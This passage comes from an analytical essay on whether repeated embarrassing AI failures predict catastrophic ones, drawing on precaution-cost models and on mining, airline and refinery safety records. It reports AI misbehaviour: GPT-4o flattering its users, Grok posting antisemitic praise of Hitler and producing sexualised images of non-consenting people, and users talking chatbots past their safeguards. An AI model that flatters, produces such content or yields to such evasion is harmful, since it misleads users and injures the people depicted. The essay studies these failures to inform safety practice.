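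Suppose instead that p = c/(c + x), with c = $1 million. Once spending is large, spending ten times as much cuts the failure rate to about a tenth, which is roughly what Christiano preferred to assume. The failure rate that minimizes the firm's precaution spending plus expected losses is then the square root of c/L. The firm fails 71% of the time when it stands to lose $2 million and 2.2% of the time when it stands to lose $2 billion. To reach 0.05%, it would have to spend about $2 billion on precaution, as much as the failure itself would cost, so it spends far less.

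The third possibility is a floor, a failure rate that no amount of precaution can get below because nobody knows how. If the same exponential curve levels off at 20%, higher stakes still lead the firm to spend more, but its failure rate falls only to 20%. If the possible loss then rose from $2 billion to $2 trillion, the extra precaution would barely lower the failure rate.

| How failure falls with spending | If failure costs the firm $2 million | If failure costs the firm $2 billion |
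|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | 50% failure for $0.69 million | 0.05% failure for $7.6 million |
| In inverse proportion | 71% failure for $0.41 million | 2.2% failure for $44 million |
| Exponentially, to a floor of 20% | 70% failure for $0.47 million | 20% failure for $7.4 million |

Graham's reply works best on the exponential curve, where a company that does little about low-stakes failures can still make serious ones very rare at modest cost. Christiano's preferred curve supports the reply less well. On that curve, a company that responds sensibly to the stakes still accepts a 2.2% risk of disaster per launch, which leaves only about an 80% chance of getting through ten launches without one. That might be tolerable for a rocket company, but hardly for anyone whose failure could be irreversible. The commenter who expected logarithmic returns assumed an even slower curve.

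Yudkowsky's position implies a high minimum risk for the first superintelligence. He doesn't think that people building one in a hurry, under anything like present conditions, could reduce the risk by taking more care. Research might eventually lower that minimum, but until then a firm can avoid the risk only by not launching. Yudkowsky drew that conclusion himself, writing that the law can't compel a blind man to pass a vision test but can refuse to let him drive.

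The model also supports part of Yudkowsky's argument from easier tasks. Suppose a species' precautions were a thousand times as effective as humans', with k at 1,000 per $1 million. Facing a loss of only $2 million, it would fail 0.05% of the time and spend less than $8,000 on precaution. Frequent cheap failures do show that humans aren't like this, because success is not nearly free for them, which is the extra cost Christiano conceded. But on the exponential curve, humans can reach the same 0.05% by paying more when the stakes are a thousand times higher. They need to be as capable as that species only if the failure rate has a floor or if nobody is willing to pay.

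A cheap failure is poor evidence about which curve applies. At $2 million, the firm with the inverse curve fails 71% of the time and the firm with the floor fails 70%, a difference too small to detect in any realistic number of launches. But at $2 billion, one firm fails about nine times as often as the other.

Economists face the same uncertainty when they ask how much a whole society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that people should be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year. But he says the right amount depends on how effective the spending is. Most versions of his model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. A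 company would count only its own losses and so would spend less.

### How much a repeat is worth as evidence

When a company has failed in a known way, one explanation is that it couldn't reliably prevent the failure even with hard work ("cannot"). Another is that hard work would prevent the failure, but the company hasn't thought the work worthwhile ("does not try"). An observer who has no idea which is true starts at even odds.

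Suppose that the failure is cheap and the company repeats it without having made much effort. A company that cannot prevent it would very likely repeat it, say with probability 0.9. A company that doesn't try would probably repeat it too, say with probability 0.7. These numbers are invented, but the second has to be fairly high, since failures that nobody works to prevent tend to come back. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new probability for "cannot" is

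0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%.

The repeat has moved the observer by six percentage points. If the company had instead spent heavily on preventing the failure and it happened anyway, the numbers would be further apart. Let the chance be 0.8 for a company that cannot prevent it, since even ineffective effort might help a little. For a company that can prevent it when it tries, let the chance be 0.2. The probability of "cannot" then rises to

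0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

How far a failure should shift someone's belief depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 4 for the repeat that followed real effort and about 1.3 for the cheap one. The low ratio for cheap repeats would explain why Starship changed so few minds. After a cheap repeat, somebody who was 90% sure of "cannot" would go to 92%, and somebody at 10% would go to between 12% and 13%. Both could honestly say that the failure fitted what they already believed.

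Evidence from low-stakes repeats could in principle add up. Six independent repeats would move the observer from even odds to 82%, slightly further than one repeat despite substantial effort to prevent it. But repeats by one company are rarely independent. If nobody there thinks a certain failure is worth preventing, that explains all six, so six repeats under the same management may provide little more evidence than one or two.

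A failure that doesn't recur can be more informative than one that does. On the same numbers, a company that made little effort would avoid a repeat with probability 0.1 if it couldn't prevent the failure and 0.3 if it could. One release without a repeat would then lower the probability of "cannot" from 50% to 25%, far more than a low-stakes repeat would raise it. A list of scandals leaves out such releases, which are some of the best evidence that companies can do better.

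80,000 Hours suspects carelessness at xAI, but a company that could prevent a disaster and is too careless to do so is no safer than one that can't. If a company isn't trying, that is reassuring only if it would start trying when the stakes rise, and a repeated low-stakes failure is no evidence that it would.

### How to tell whether a company was trying

Christiano judged SpaceX's effort by whether the failure surprised the company and whether the company had gone to much trouble to avoid it. Both are good signs, and evidence of either is more reliable if it dates from before the failure. Afterwards, a company that wants to look responsible may claim that it tried hard, and one that wants to look competent may claim that it never minded failing. Musk gave his 50% odds in advance, when he had less reason to make excuses.

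What a company gave up to prevent a failure is better evidence that it tried than its surprise at the failure, because a company can be surprised by a danger it never considered. It might have delayed a launch, dropped a feature it wanted, or paid for tests that could have stopped the release. When a failure happens twice, the most important evidence is what the company did in between. A promise to do better is weak evidence of effort unless the company also changed how it works.

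The Starship launch also damaged the launch pad, and this second failure is a harder case than the lost rocket. National Geographic described the pad as the only hardware that wasn't considered expendable, and a few days before the launch Musk had said, "Just don't blow up the pad." The rocket got clear, but SpaceX still had to repair the pad before flying again. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post noted that dust and debris had reached inhabited areas, much further than the company had projected.

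The broken pad shows very little about what SpaceX's engineers could have built, because the company declined to delay the launch to protect it. SpaceX had said it wanted to avoid this failure. But as Mowshowitz understood it, the company launched without the pad it had intended to use simply because nobody wanted to wait for it, even though SpaceX wasn't in much of a race.

The Starship failure is harder to explain on the rational-tolerance view, which predicts that companies will take more care over what they most want to keep. SpaceX may also have misjudged how much it stood to lose. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Starship until it had investigated, and Mowshowitz thought that a hostile government could have used the failure to end the programme. He didn't think this likely, since a prediction market still gave Starship a 73% chance of reaching orbit that year. But firms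 act on the loss they expect, so on the exponential curve, a firm that expects to lose $2 million when it stands to lose $2 billion will accept a 50% chance of failure and consider that sensible.

Even a failure that recurs despite great effort shows only what a company could not do at the time. Early versions of Starship's upper stage crashed four times before one landed upright in 2021, according to Fortune. If SpaceX was doing all it could to land them, the fourth crash was good evidence that it didn't yet know how, and it learned how only because it could afford a fifth attempt. If it was launching cheap prototypes to see what broke, the crashes were just part of finding out quickly. Someone who saw only the crashes couldn't tell which was true without knowing how much SpaceX had spent on preventing each one.

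## Which repeated AI failures had the companies tried hard to prevent?

Companies had seriously tried to prevent few of the commonly cited failures, if trying seriously means giving something up beforehand. OpenAI had an elaborate review process when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but none of its launch tests measured flattery. xAI kept changing Grok's instructions and learned from the public what the changes did. Successful prevention gets less attention. In early 2026, reporters found that Grok would often make sexualised pictures of people who had not consented, while tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests.

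### How the flattering GPT-4o passed review

In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, each candidate went through several kinds of check before release:

- Automated tests measured its skill at mathematics, coding and conversation, and also looked at its personality.
- Experienced staff talked to it at length to see whether it behaved as it should. They called these sessions "vibe checks".
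- Safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and a bad result could block the launch. If a model might be among the most capable yet, OpenAI also tested whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged flattery. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and had not told its staff testers to look for it. Some testers worried more about the model's changed tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off.

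The new version did well in automated tests and trial users liked it, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

More user trials of the same kind would probably not have helped. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a flattering model may score well in a trial that measures whether users like its answers. Users' ratings had probably skewed the training as well, so similar preferences may have helped to cause the problem and then made the trial results look good.

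OpenAI could easily have avoided the failure by delaying one update, to a product that already worked, while somebody looked into the testers' complaint. It didn't, so the April 2025 failure belongs among those that a company made little effort to prevent, even though OpenAI put a lot of effort into other checks. The evidence for this is fairly good. OpenAI wrote its account afterward, when it had a reputation to repair, but it volunteered the damaging fact that its own testers had noticed something.

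The episode partly supports the rational-tolerance view. OpenAI let tests for severe misuse stop a launch and had no such test for flattery, which it considered less serious. But it had also underestimated the danger. In its post-mortem, OpenAI admits that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year before, and that this had not been a main concern. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, put the number of users at 500 million a week. If flattery put a hypothetical one in 100,000 of them at serious risk, that would be 5,000 people.

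OpenAI reacted quickly once it saw the problem. By the Sunday after the release, it had decided something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm until it could withdraw the update.

OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch reviews and would let problems of personality, reliability, deception or false statements block a release, even when user trials went well. This commitment is more substantial than an apology because it could require the company to hold back a popular model. But OpenAI was only announcing the rule, and did not report a launch that it had stopped. When Yudkowsky and Soares complained that August that sycophancy was still a problem, their complaint had more force than it would have had in April, because OpenAI had since said that it was testing for sycophancy.

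### False statements and misuse

Companies have had a strong commercial reason to stop chatbots from confidently stating falsehoods, which developers call hallucination, because customers save little time if they have to check every answer. Hallucination has still persisted across generations of models, so it is a better candidate than MechaHitler for a failure that companies cannot yet prevent.

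But according to OpenAI's post-mortem, before May 2025 the company tested its models for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to decide whether to launch. It was trying to prevent these problems, but only up to a point, since it still released models that had them. That models keep making false statements suggests that nobody has found an easy fix. It doesn't show what a company could achieve if it refused to release a model until the rate of false statements fell below some limit, because OpenAI had not set such a limit.

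Misuse safeguards are a clearer case of companies trying hard without fully succeeding. They could already block a launch at OpenAI in 2025, yet users have still talked ChatGPT past its rules, according to Social Media Today's *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*. To prevent misuse, a company has to anticipate people who are looking for gaps. Flattery and hallucination occur without anyone trying to cause them, so they ought to be easier to find before a launch.

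### Quick changes to Grok

xAI made specific promises after Grok's "white genocide" replies of May 2025. According to the article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, it would stop employees from changing the system prompt without authorisation, publish the prompt so that outsiders could inspect it, and monitor Grok constantly so that it could respond faster when its automated systems missed something. Speed mattered, because in both February and May users of X had noticed the trouble first.

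The July failure tested those promises. On July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. According to xAI's account in Engadget, the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. It stayed online for 16 hours, until the following afternoon. xAI had said it would be watching, and antisemitic posts on a public account should have been quicker to catch than an obscure fault.

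The published prompt was also of limited use. Zvi Mowshowitz collected users' reactions in *No, Grok, No* as the episode unfolded. One user had noticed that Grok's political answers changed while the published prompt stayed the same. Others later searched the prompt for a cause. Some blamed a single line, and one pointed out that xAI had made a much larger edit two days earlier, which removed advice to be cautious about posts on X and web search results. Mowshowitz thought the single line could not have caused the behavior by itself and that xAI had probably also trained the model further.

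xAI itself blamed the discarded instructions and not the underlying model, as The Decoder reported, but Musk did blame the model. On July 12 he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. He expected the next model to be much better.

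Both explanations could be partly true, since stray instructions may do more damage to a badly trained model. But if Musk was right about the model, correcting the instructions fixed only part of the cause. Either way, xAI's May precautions were too narrow, because they guarded against employees editing the prompt without permission and the next failure came from a software update. Testing Grok's answers before any change went live might have caught both failures. Mowshowitz also thinks xAI should have tested the prompt edits first, even if they looked harmless.

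How hard xAI's task was depends on what it wanted. Musk complained that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing Grok and MechaHitler. An AI developer who posts under the name Roon agreed that making even a centrist model is very hard, because the internet's authoritative writing leans left. He thought it would take great care and perhaps thousands of tasteful example answers to touchy questions. Mowshowitz blamed a lack of skill and called the failure highly avoidable.

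These views are compatible. It may be hard to build a chatbot that has Musk's preferred politics and never drifts into extremism, but a company can keep its chatbot from praising Hitler in public by not releasing it until it works. The version of Grok that people used in private did not go wrong in July, according to the reports Mowshowitz had seen, so xAI had a better-behaved Grok and could have kept the public one closer to it. Several hours of prompt editing is little effort for a problem that Roon thought would take thousands of examples to solve.

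Yudkowsky joked at the time that AI companies train on "unfiltered sewage" because filtering it might cost 2% more. The 2% isn't a measurement, but knowing the real cost would settle how much the failure shows about what xAI was able to do. If 2% were roughly right, it would show almost nothing.

### What did the embarrassment cost?

On July 14, 2025, six days after Grok's posts about Hitler, xAI announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that xAI had also set up a division to sell Grok to governments and joined the list of suppliers from which federal agencies can buy. The scandal didn't stop the announcement, but the department had presumably been considering the contract since before the posts, so the award doesn't mean that officials judged the posts harmless. In September,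 Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking the department to explain its decision (*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

The companies did suffer some losses. Turkey banned Grok for insulting its president. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned that week, but she gave no reason, so linking her departure to the episode would be a guess. xAI also had to switch off the public chatbot for a while and pay engineers to rewrite part of its system. Neither xAI nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time, so there is no share price to show how investors reacted to either episode. OpenAI's loss is just as hard to identify. It had to withdraw an update, but trial users had liked it, and OpenAI's accounts of the episode mention no loss of customers or revenue.

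None of this amounts to an estimate in dollars. It does support one premise of the rational-tolerance view, that embarrassment costs a company little.

The Pentagon contract is less comforting for people who hold that view, because the view depends on something making companies take more care when the stakes are high. A buyer that needs reliability could do this by refusing to deal with a supplier whose controls have just failed in public. In this case, the military went ahead with the contract even though it had more at stake than embarrassment.

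### What changed when the price rose?

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualised pictures, which it posted publicly. This doesn't fit the definition of a low-stakes failure, because deleting a picture does not undo the harm to the person in it. For xAI, however, the consequences were at first as minor as in the earlier scandals, and then became serious. The case is therefore a rare chance to see whether xAI behaves differently when the same failure has worse consequences for the company.

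Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that at the peak, people used Grok thousands of times an hour to undress others in images without their consent. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported that more than half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and about four-fifths of those people appeared to be women. Some victims were children. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

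The companies had done little to prepare. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their own services, but the three annual reports X had filed did not mention Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also repeats a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She puts the number of monthly users at 83.5 million at the end of that year.

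She concludes that xAI had removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. That is one legal scholar's opinion, but two state attorneys general made a related claim in November 2026, when they sued several of Musk's companies. They allege that xAI built Grok's "spicy mode" to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). If a court agrees, that would mean xAI wanted to sell at least some of the sexual images rather than prevent them, and failed to keep people who had not consented out of them.

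The consequences grew within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, wrote to X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is more, and in the worst cases ask a court to have a site blocked.

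xAI could change Grok quickly when it had a reason to. Musk at first defended users' right to make whatever the law allowed. Under threat of bans, xAI then changed Grok's code and limited image generation to paying users, according to Social Media Today. By January 15, ten days after Ofcom's first letter and about three weeks after the flood of images began, Ofcom was calling X's new measures a "welcome development", according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

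The measures reduced the number of images but did not stop them. After X announced its new limits, nine reporters prompted Grok repeatedly and found that it still made sexualised images of people, sometimes after they had told it that the person did not consent (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). By then, Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in large numbers (the Irish Examiner's version, *Grok still produces sexualized images*).

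Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round of these tests and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second. With so few prompts, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so the tests are weak evidence that Grok's safeguards improved between rounds and much stronger evidence that they were still poor.

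According to the same summary, systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests. These refusals are better evidence of what xAI could have done than any number of repeated failures by Grok. If nobody knew how to make an image tool refuse such requests, the rivals would have failed too. The refusals are also cases where effort worked, and they would not have made the news if Grok had not failed the same test. They show that a company could stop plain requests with the methods available in early 2026, although a few refusals do not prove that nobody can get past those systems.

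Social Media Today partly defends xAI, arguing that users can word a request in endless ways, so a company may never be able to block every misuse. That may explain why a few images get through a good safeguard, but not why Grok complied with most of the reporters' prompts. Social Media Today also suspects that xAI's main response was to restrict access to the tool in order to calm the public, and says the company could be doing more.

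In June *WIRED* reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures and videos made with Grok and found that dozens led to sexualised material, some of it showing people who had not consented. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that some of this material became unavailable after *WIRED* asked about it. It also reported the preliminary findings of Canada's privacy commissioner, who thought xAI might have broken the law by not building in safeguards from the start and had seen no evidence that the safeguards added later worked.

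SpaceX, which had become xAI's parent company, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims. InternetUA says the sum covers several claims, including some about Grok, whereas Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) attributes all of it to Grok. Even a tenth of the $530 million would pay fifty safety engineers for a year at $1 million each, compared with the two or three people xAI reportedly had. If prevention would have cost anything like that, the company either badly underestimated what the failure could cost or valued the feature enough to take the risk.

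xAI seems to have taken precautions where failures posed the most risk to the company rather than where they did the most harm. It acted first on Grok's public account, where everyone could see the pictures and regulators could most easily intervene, while reporters could still get them in private. British law left a similar gap. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images because the Online Safety Act does not cover the way it produces them. But acting on the public account also let xAI remove the most images at once, so the order in which it acted is weak evidence at best that it put its own interests first.

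A company facing higher penalties for a failure can also try to get those penalties reduced. In July 2026 xAI asked a federal court to block a Minnesota law against apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. National Memo's *Musk Fighting To Protect AI Apps (Such As Grok)* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, presents this as a defence of the images. xAI may have had other objections to the law, but if it won, it would face lower penalties in Minnesota for the same failure. A model in which firms can respond to danger only by spending more on precaution omits this option.

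X did thoroughly fix one related fault. While investigating, Ofcom found that some users could see pornography on X without proving they were adults. X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without deciding whether X had broken the law. The speed of the correction suggests that X could always have fixed the fault and had either missed it or left it alone.

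It is harder to judge how much X did to keep known images of child abuse off its platform. X says that it uses automated filters and other tools to detect them, and that it acted against 780,000 accounts in a single month. *The New York Times* still found more than 75 previously flagged images posted between January and June 2026, some of which stayed up long enough to collect hundreds of views, according to Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises*. The number of accounts depends on the size of the problem as well as on X's effort, but this looks more like a serious but incomplete effort than anything xAI did to prepare Grok for the requests of December.

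Regulators have been slower than xAI. In October 2026 Ofcom reported that X was meeting agreed targets for reviewing complaints faster, and disclosed new restrictions on Grok, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). But nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even provisional findings against X. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in December, when an EU ban on AI tools that make such images took effect. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of losing a tenth of its revenue some years from now will treat that as a cost of about 1% of revenue, and may decide that a popular feature is worth that much.

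## In other industries, do small failures predict large ones?

Other industries have had enough accidents to test whether small ones predict large ones, and the answer seems to depend mostly on whether the two have the same causes. Safety managers in mines and factories have long assumed that a workplace with many small accidents will probably have a serious one sooner or later, and that preventing the small ones helps to prevent the serious one. Anyone who infers a future catastrophe from Grok's blunders assumes something similar about AI companies.

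### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, published the best-known version of the assumption that small failures predict large ones. After analysing about 50,000 incidents, he proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. A layered diagram of these numbers is known as the "safety triangle". Safety specialists took it to mean that the proportions are roughly constant and that small and large accidents have similar causes.

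The ratio is not evidence for the second claim. Minor accidents outnumber major ones in almost every activity, so the totals would form a triangle even if their causes were unrelated. A city has many more bicycle thefts than murders, but nobody expects better bicycle locks to reduce murders. Heinrich's original data are also no longer available, so nobody can check his count.

A better test is whether workplaces with more small accidents go on to have more deaths. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, checked whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next, using data on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. There were 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a given year.

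Before a year with a death, mines averaged 5.5 injuries that led to missed days of work or restricted duties, compared with 0.5 before other years. Much of that gap exists because larger mines have more accidents of every kind. Per 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 people work in a year, the averages were 3.6 and 1.7.

Yorio and Moore then estimated how much each extra accident of a given kind multiplied the odds of a death the following year. They first looked at each kind alone, then adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of accident.

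| Each extra accident in the previous year | Odds of a fatal year multiply by | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury costing days off or restricted duties | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable incident with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

After adjustment, ordinary injuries had almost no predictive value. Incidents that hurt nobody still had slight predictive value, and ten more of them were associated with about 22% higher odds of a death. Per hour worked, these incidents were nearly seven times as common before a year with a death as before other years, a much wider gap than for injuries that caused days off work.

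About three-quarters of the harmless incidents were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed somebody. Yorio and Moore speculate that such incidents share more causes with deaths than ordinary injuries do. If they are right, a rockfall that hits nobody is better evidence about a mine's risk of a death than a worker's sprained wrist is.

They also found a clearer triangle when they sorted mines by total working days lost, but they chose the cut-offs after trying various ones, which makes a pattern easier to find. They conclude that mines with fewer small accidents should have fewer deaths, by some unknown proportion. The data show only that mines with more small accidents tend to have more deaths. A mine dug into unstable rock may have more of both, and preventing sprained wrists there wouldn't make the roof any safer.

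### Airlines and building sites

Airline data show nearly the opposite. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang studied major US carriers from January 1990 to March 1996. For each carrier, they compared the rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. The correlation was −0.10 for minor incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. Carriers with more non-fatal events tended to have a slightly lower risk of passenger death, and this relation was stronger for more serious events.

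That result doesn't fit Heinrich's theory, but the study is too small to show that the relation is really negative. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation at least that far from zero would turn up by chance about one time in three. Barnett and Wang themselves found that luck could explain the differences in passenger deaths between the big carriers. USAir's passengers faced about five times the risk of other big carriers' passengers between 1987 and 1996, but only about a fifth of it in the decade before.

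When luck matters this much, even an excellent warning sign would look weak. Suppose a carrier's rate of minor trouble reflected its true danger perfectly, but chance accounted for 90% of the variation in the carriers' death records. The correlation between the two would be only √0.1, or about 0.32. The airline figures therefore show that nobody could use minor trouble to pick out the dangerous airlines, but not that minor trouble is uninformative.

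Barnett and Wang also present evidence from the whole industry. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major US carriers, while the risk of death fell to a third of its earlier level. The rise in reports therefore did not mean that flying had become more dangerous.

In *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that deaths in Finnish construction between 1977 and 1991 were more common when non-fatal accidents were less common, and the relation was statistically significant. The death rate also rose as the volume of building work fell. Saloniemi and Oksanen took this as support for the idea that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes. But they studied the industry as a whole, so their result doesn't directly show whether firms with higher rates of non-fatal accidents also have higher death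 rates.

American figures have prompted similar worries. *Worker fatalities at 8-year high* (Mehta, 2018) reports that workplace incidents fell from 8.5 to 3.0 per 200,000 hours between 1993 and 2016, while deaths reached 5,190, the most in eight years. This is weaker evidence than the Finnish study because it compares a rate over 23 years with a count over eight, and deaths can rise as the workforce grows even if each worker is in no more danger.

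### Why the relation can disappear or reverse

If small and large accidents share no causes, a company's number of small accidents doesn't help predict whether it will have a large one. The correlation will be weak if they share only some causes. For instance, if managers' general carefulness explains a quarter of the variation in each kind of accident and nothing else connects them, the correlation will be 0.25.

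A negative relation needs further explanation. A company may have limited attention for safety, and giving more of it to wet floors and less to corroded pipes would lead to fewer falls and more explosions.

Differences in reporting can produce the same pattern even when companies have equally many small accidents. A conscientious company records its minor failures, while a negligent one may not notice them or may prefer not to write them down. The conscientious company then has more failures on record but is less likely to have a disaster. Saloniemi and Oksanen warn that reporting affects statistics on non-fatal accidents, and Yorio and Moore say the same about mines. Public scandals at AI companies are even more vulnerable to this problem, because publicity depends on how many people use the product and how closely journalists watch it. Grok answered people in public on X, so its failures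 were unusually easy to see.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that processes hydrocarbons. A distillation tower flooded and the pressure rose too high, sending out liquid that gushed from a vent stack and exploded. The explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* (2007). Many of the victims were in or near work trailers close to the stack.

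BP had been getting better at preventing injuries. After the explosion, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined the company's five American refineries. Its report distinguished personal safety, which concerns hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous materials inside the equipment (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The panel found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were acceptably safe (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*).

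Good boots make a worker less likely to slip, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing. Slips are also much more common than explosions, so they largely determine the injury rate. That rate, BP's main measure of safety, could therefore improve for years while the risk of an explosion stayed the same or grew.

The US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, used a similar measure. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

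Those deaths suggest that BP had better warning signs than its injury rate. Carolyn Merritt, the Chemical Safety Board's chair, told EHS Today's *CSB* that the company's executives in London had also received audits and studies about the refinery's condition. She said that BP responded too little and too late, and that in 2004 executives had challenged the refineries to cut another 25% from their budgets.

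The Texas City explosion shows that a good record on minor failures doesn't prove safety. A bad record doesn't necessarily mean danger either, if the minor failures have different causes from a disaster. Texas City doesn't support this second point, which rests on the same reasoning about causes and, more weakly, on the airline figures.

For AI companies, it makes more sense to sort embarrassing failures by what let them happen than by the harm they did. xAI's unapproved edits reached the public because nobody stopped them. If the same gap could let through a dangerous change, those edits resemble a rockfall that hit nobody. When users bait a chatbot into an offensive persona, the failure may be more like a slip, since it reveals little about who can copy the company's most capable model or what that model does unsupervised.

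OpenAI's approval of the flattering GPT-4o is harder to classify. Reviewers who discounted their testers' unease about flattery might do the same with a more serious problem, but OpenAI already had a stricter process for severe misuse. A company with a polite chatbot and no scandals can also have poor security, and its clean record would then be as misleading as BP's injury rate.

### Do organisations learn more from large failures?

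Even if small failures reveal a company's bad habits, a large failure might lead it to change them. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied this question using rockets that carry payloads into orbit. According to a summary in strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. It used a regression to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

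Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from success. But they learned poorly from near misses and small failures.

Madsen and Desai's example is the space shuttle. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its boosters. NASA did little to follow it up because the mission succeeded, according to *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010). A few months later, foam struck Columbia, which broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven. Much the same fault now led to an exhaustive inquiry, in which investigators went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

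Madsen and Desai found that organisations learn less from small failures than from large ones. If this is typical, Microsoft's handling of Tay is a poor guide to what an AI company would do after a disaster. The finding is much less reassuring about irreversible failures, because a company that learns properly only from disasters has to survive one first. It is also a problem for iterative deployment, which depends on learning from failures while they are small.

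However, *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* argues that the usual statistical method in this field, which it says Madsen and Desai used, can find learning where there is none. It generated sequences of 1,000 events, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. These data contained no learning, but the method still found a significant effect about half the time, when a sound test would do so one time in twenty.

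The trouble comes from counting successes and failures separately. If an analyst compares only events with the same number of past failures, each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure. The failure always comes after the largest number of successes, so success appears to make failure more likely. Past failures then tend to look as if they prevent new ones. Extra controls may weaken this bias, and the article did not rerun Madsen and Desai's own analysis, so their result may still be right. Its corrected analysis of liver transplants, though, found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failed operations.

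Observational studies of workplaces give less reason to expect organizations to learn from small failures. The same article quotes a 2003 paper by Tucker and Edmondson, who studied hospital nursing in detail and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day. This finding is closer to the record of chatbots than to the hope that each small failure makes the next system safer.

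### Rockets with and without people

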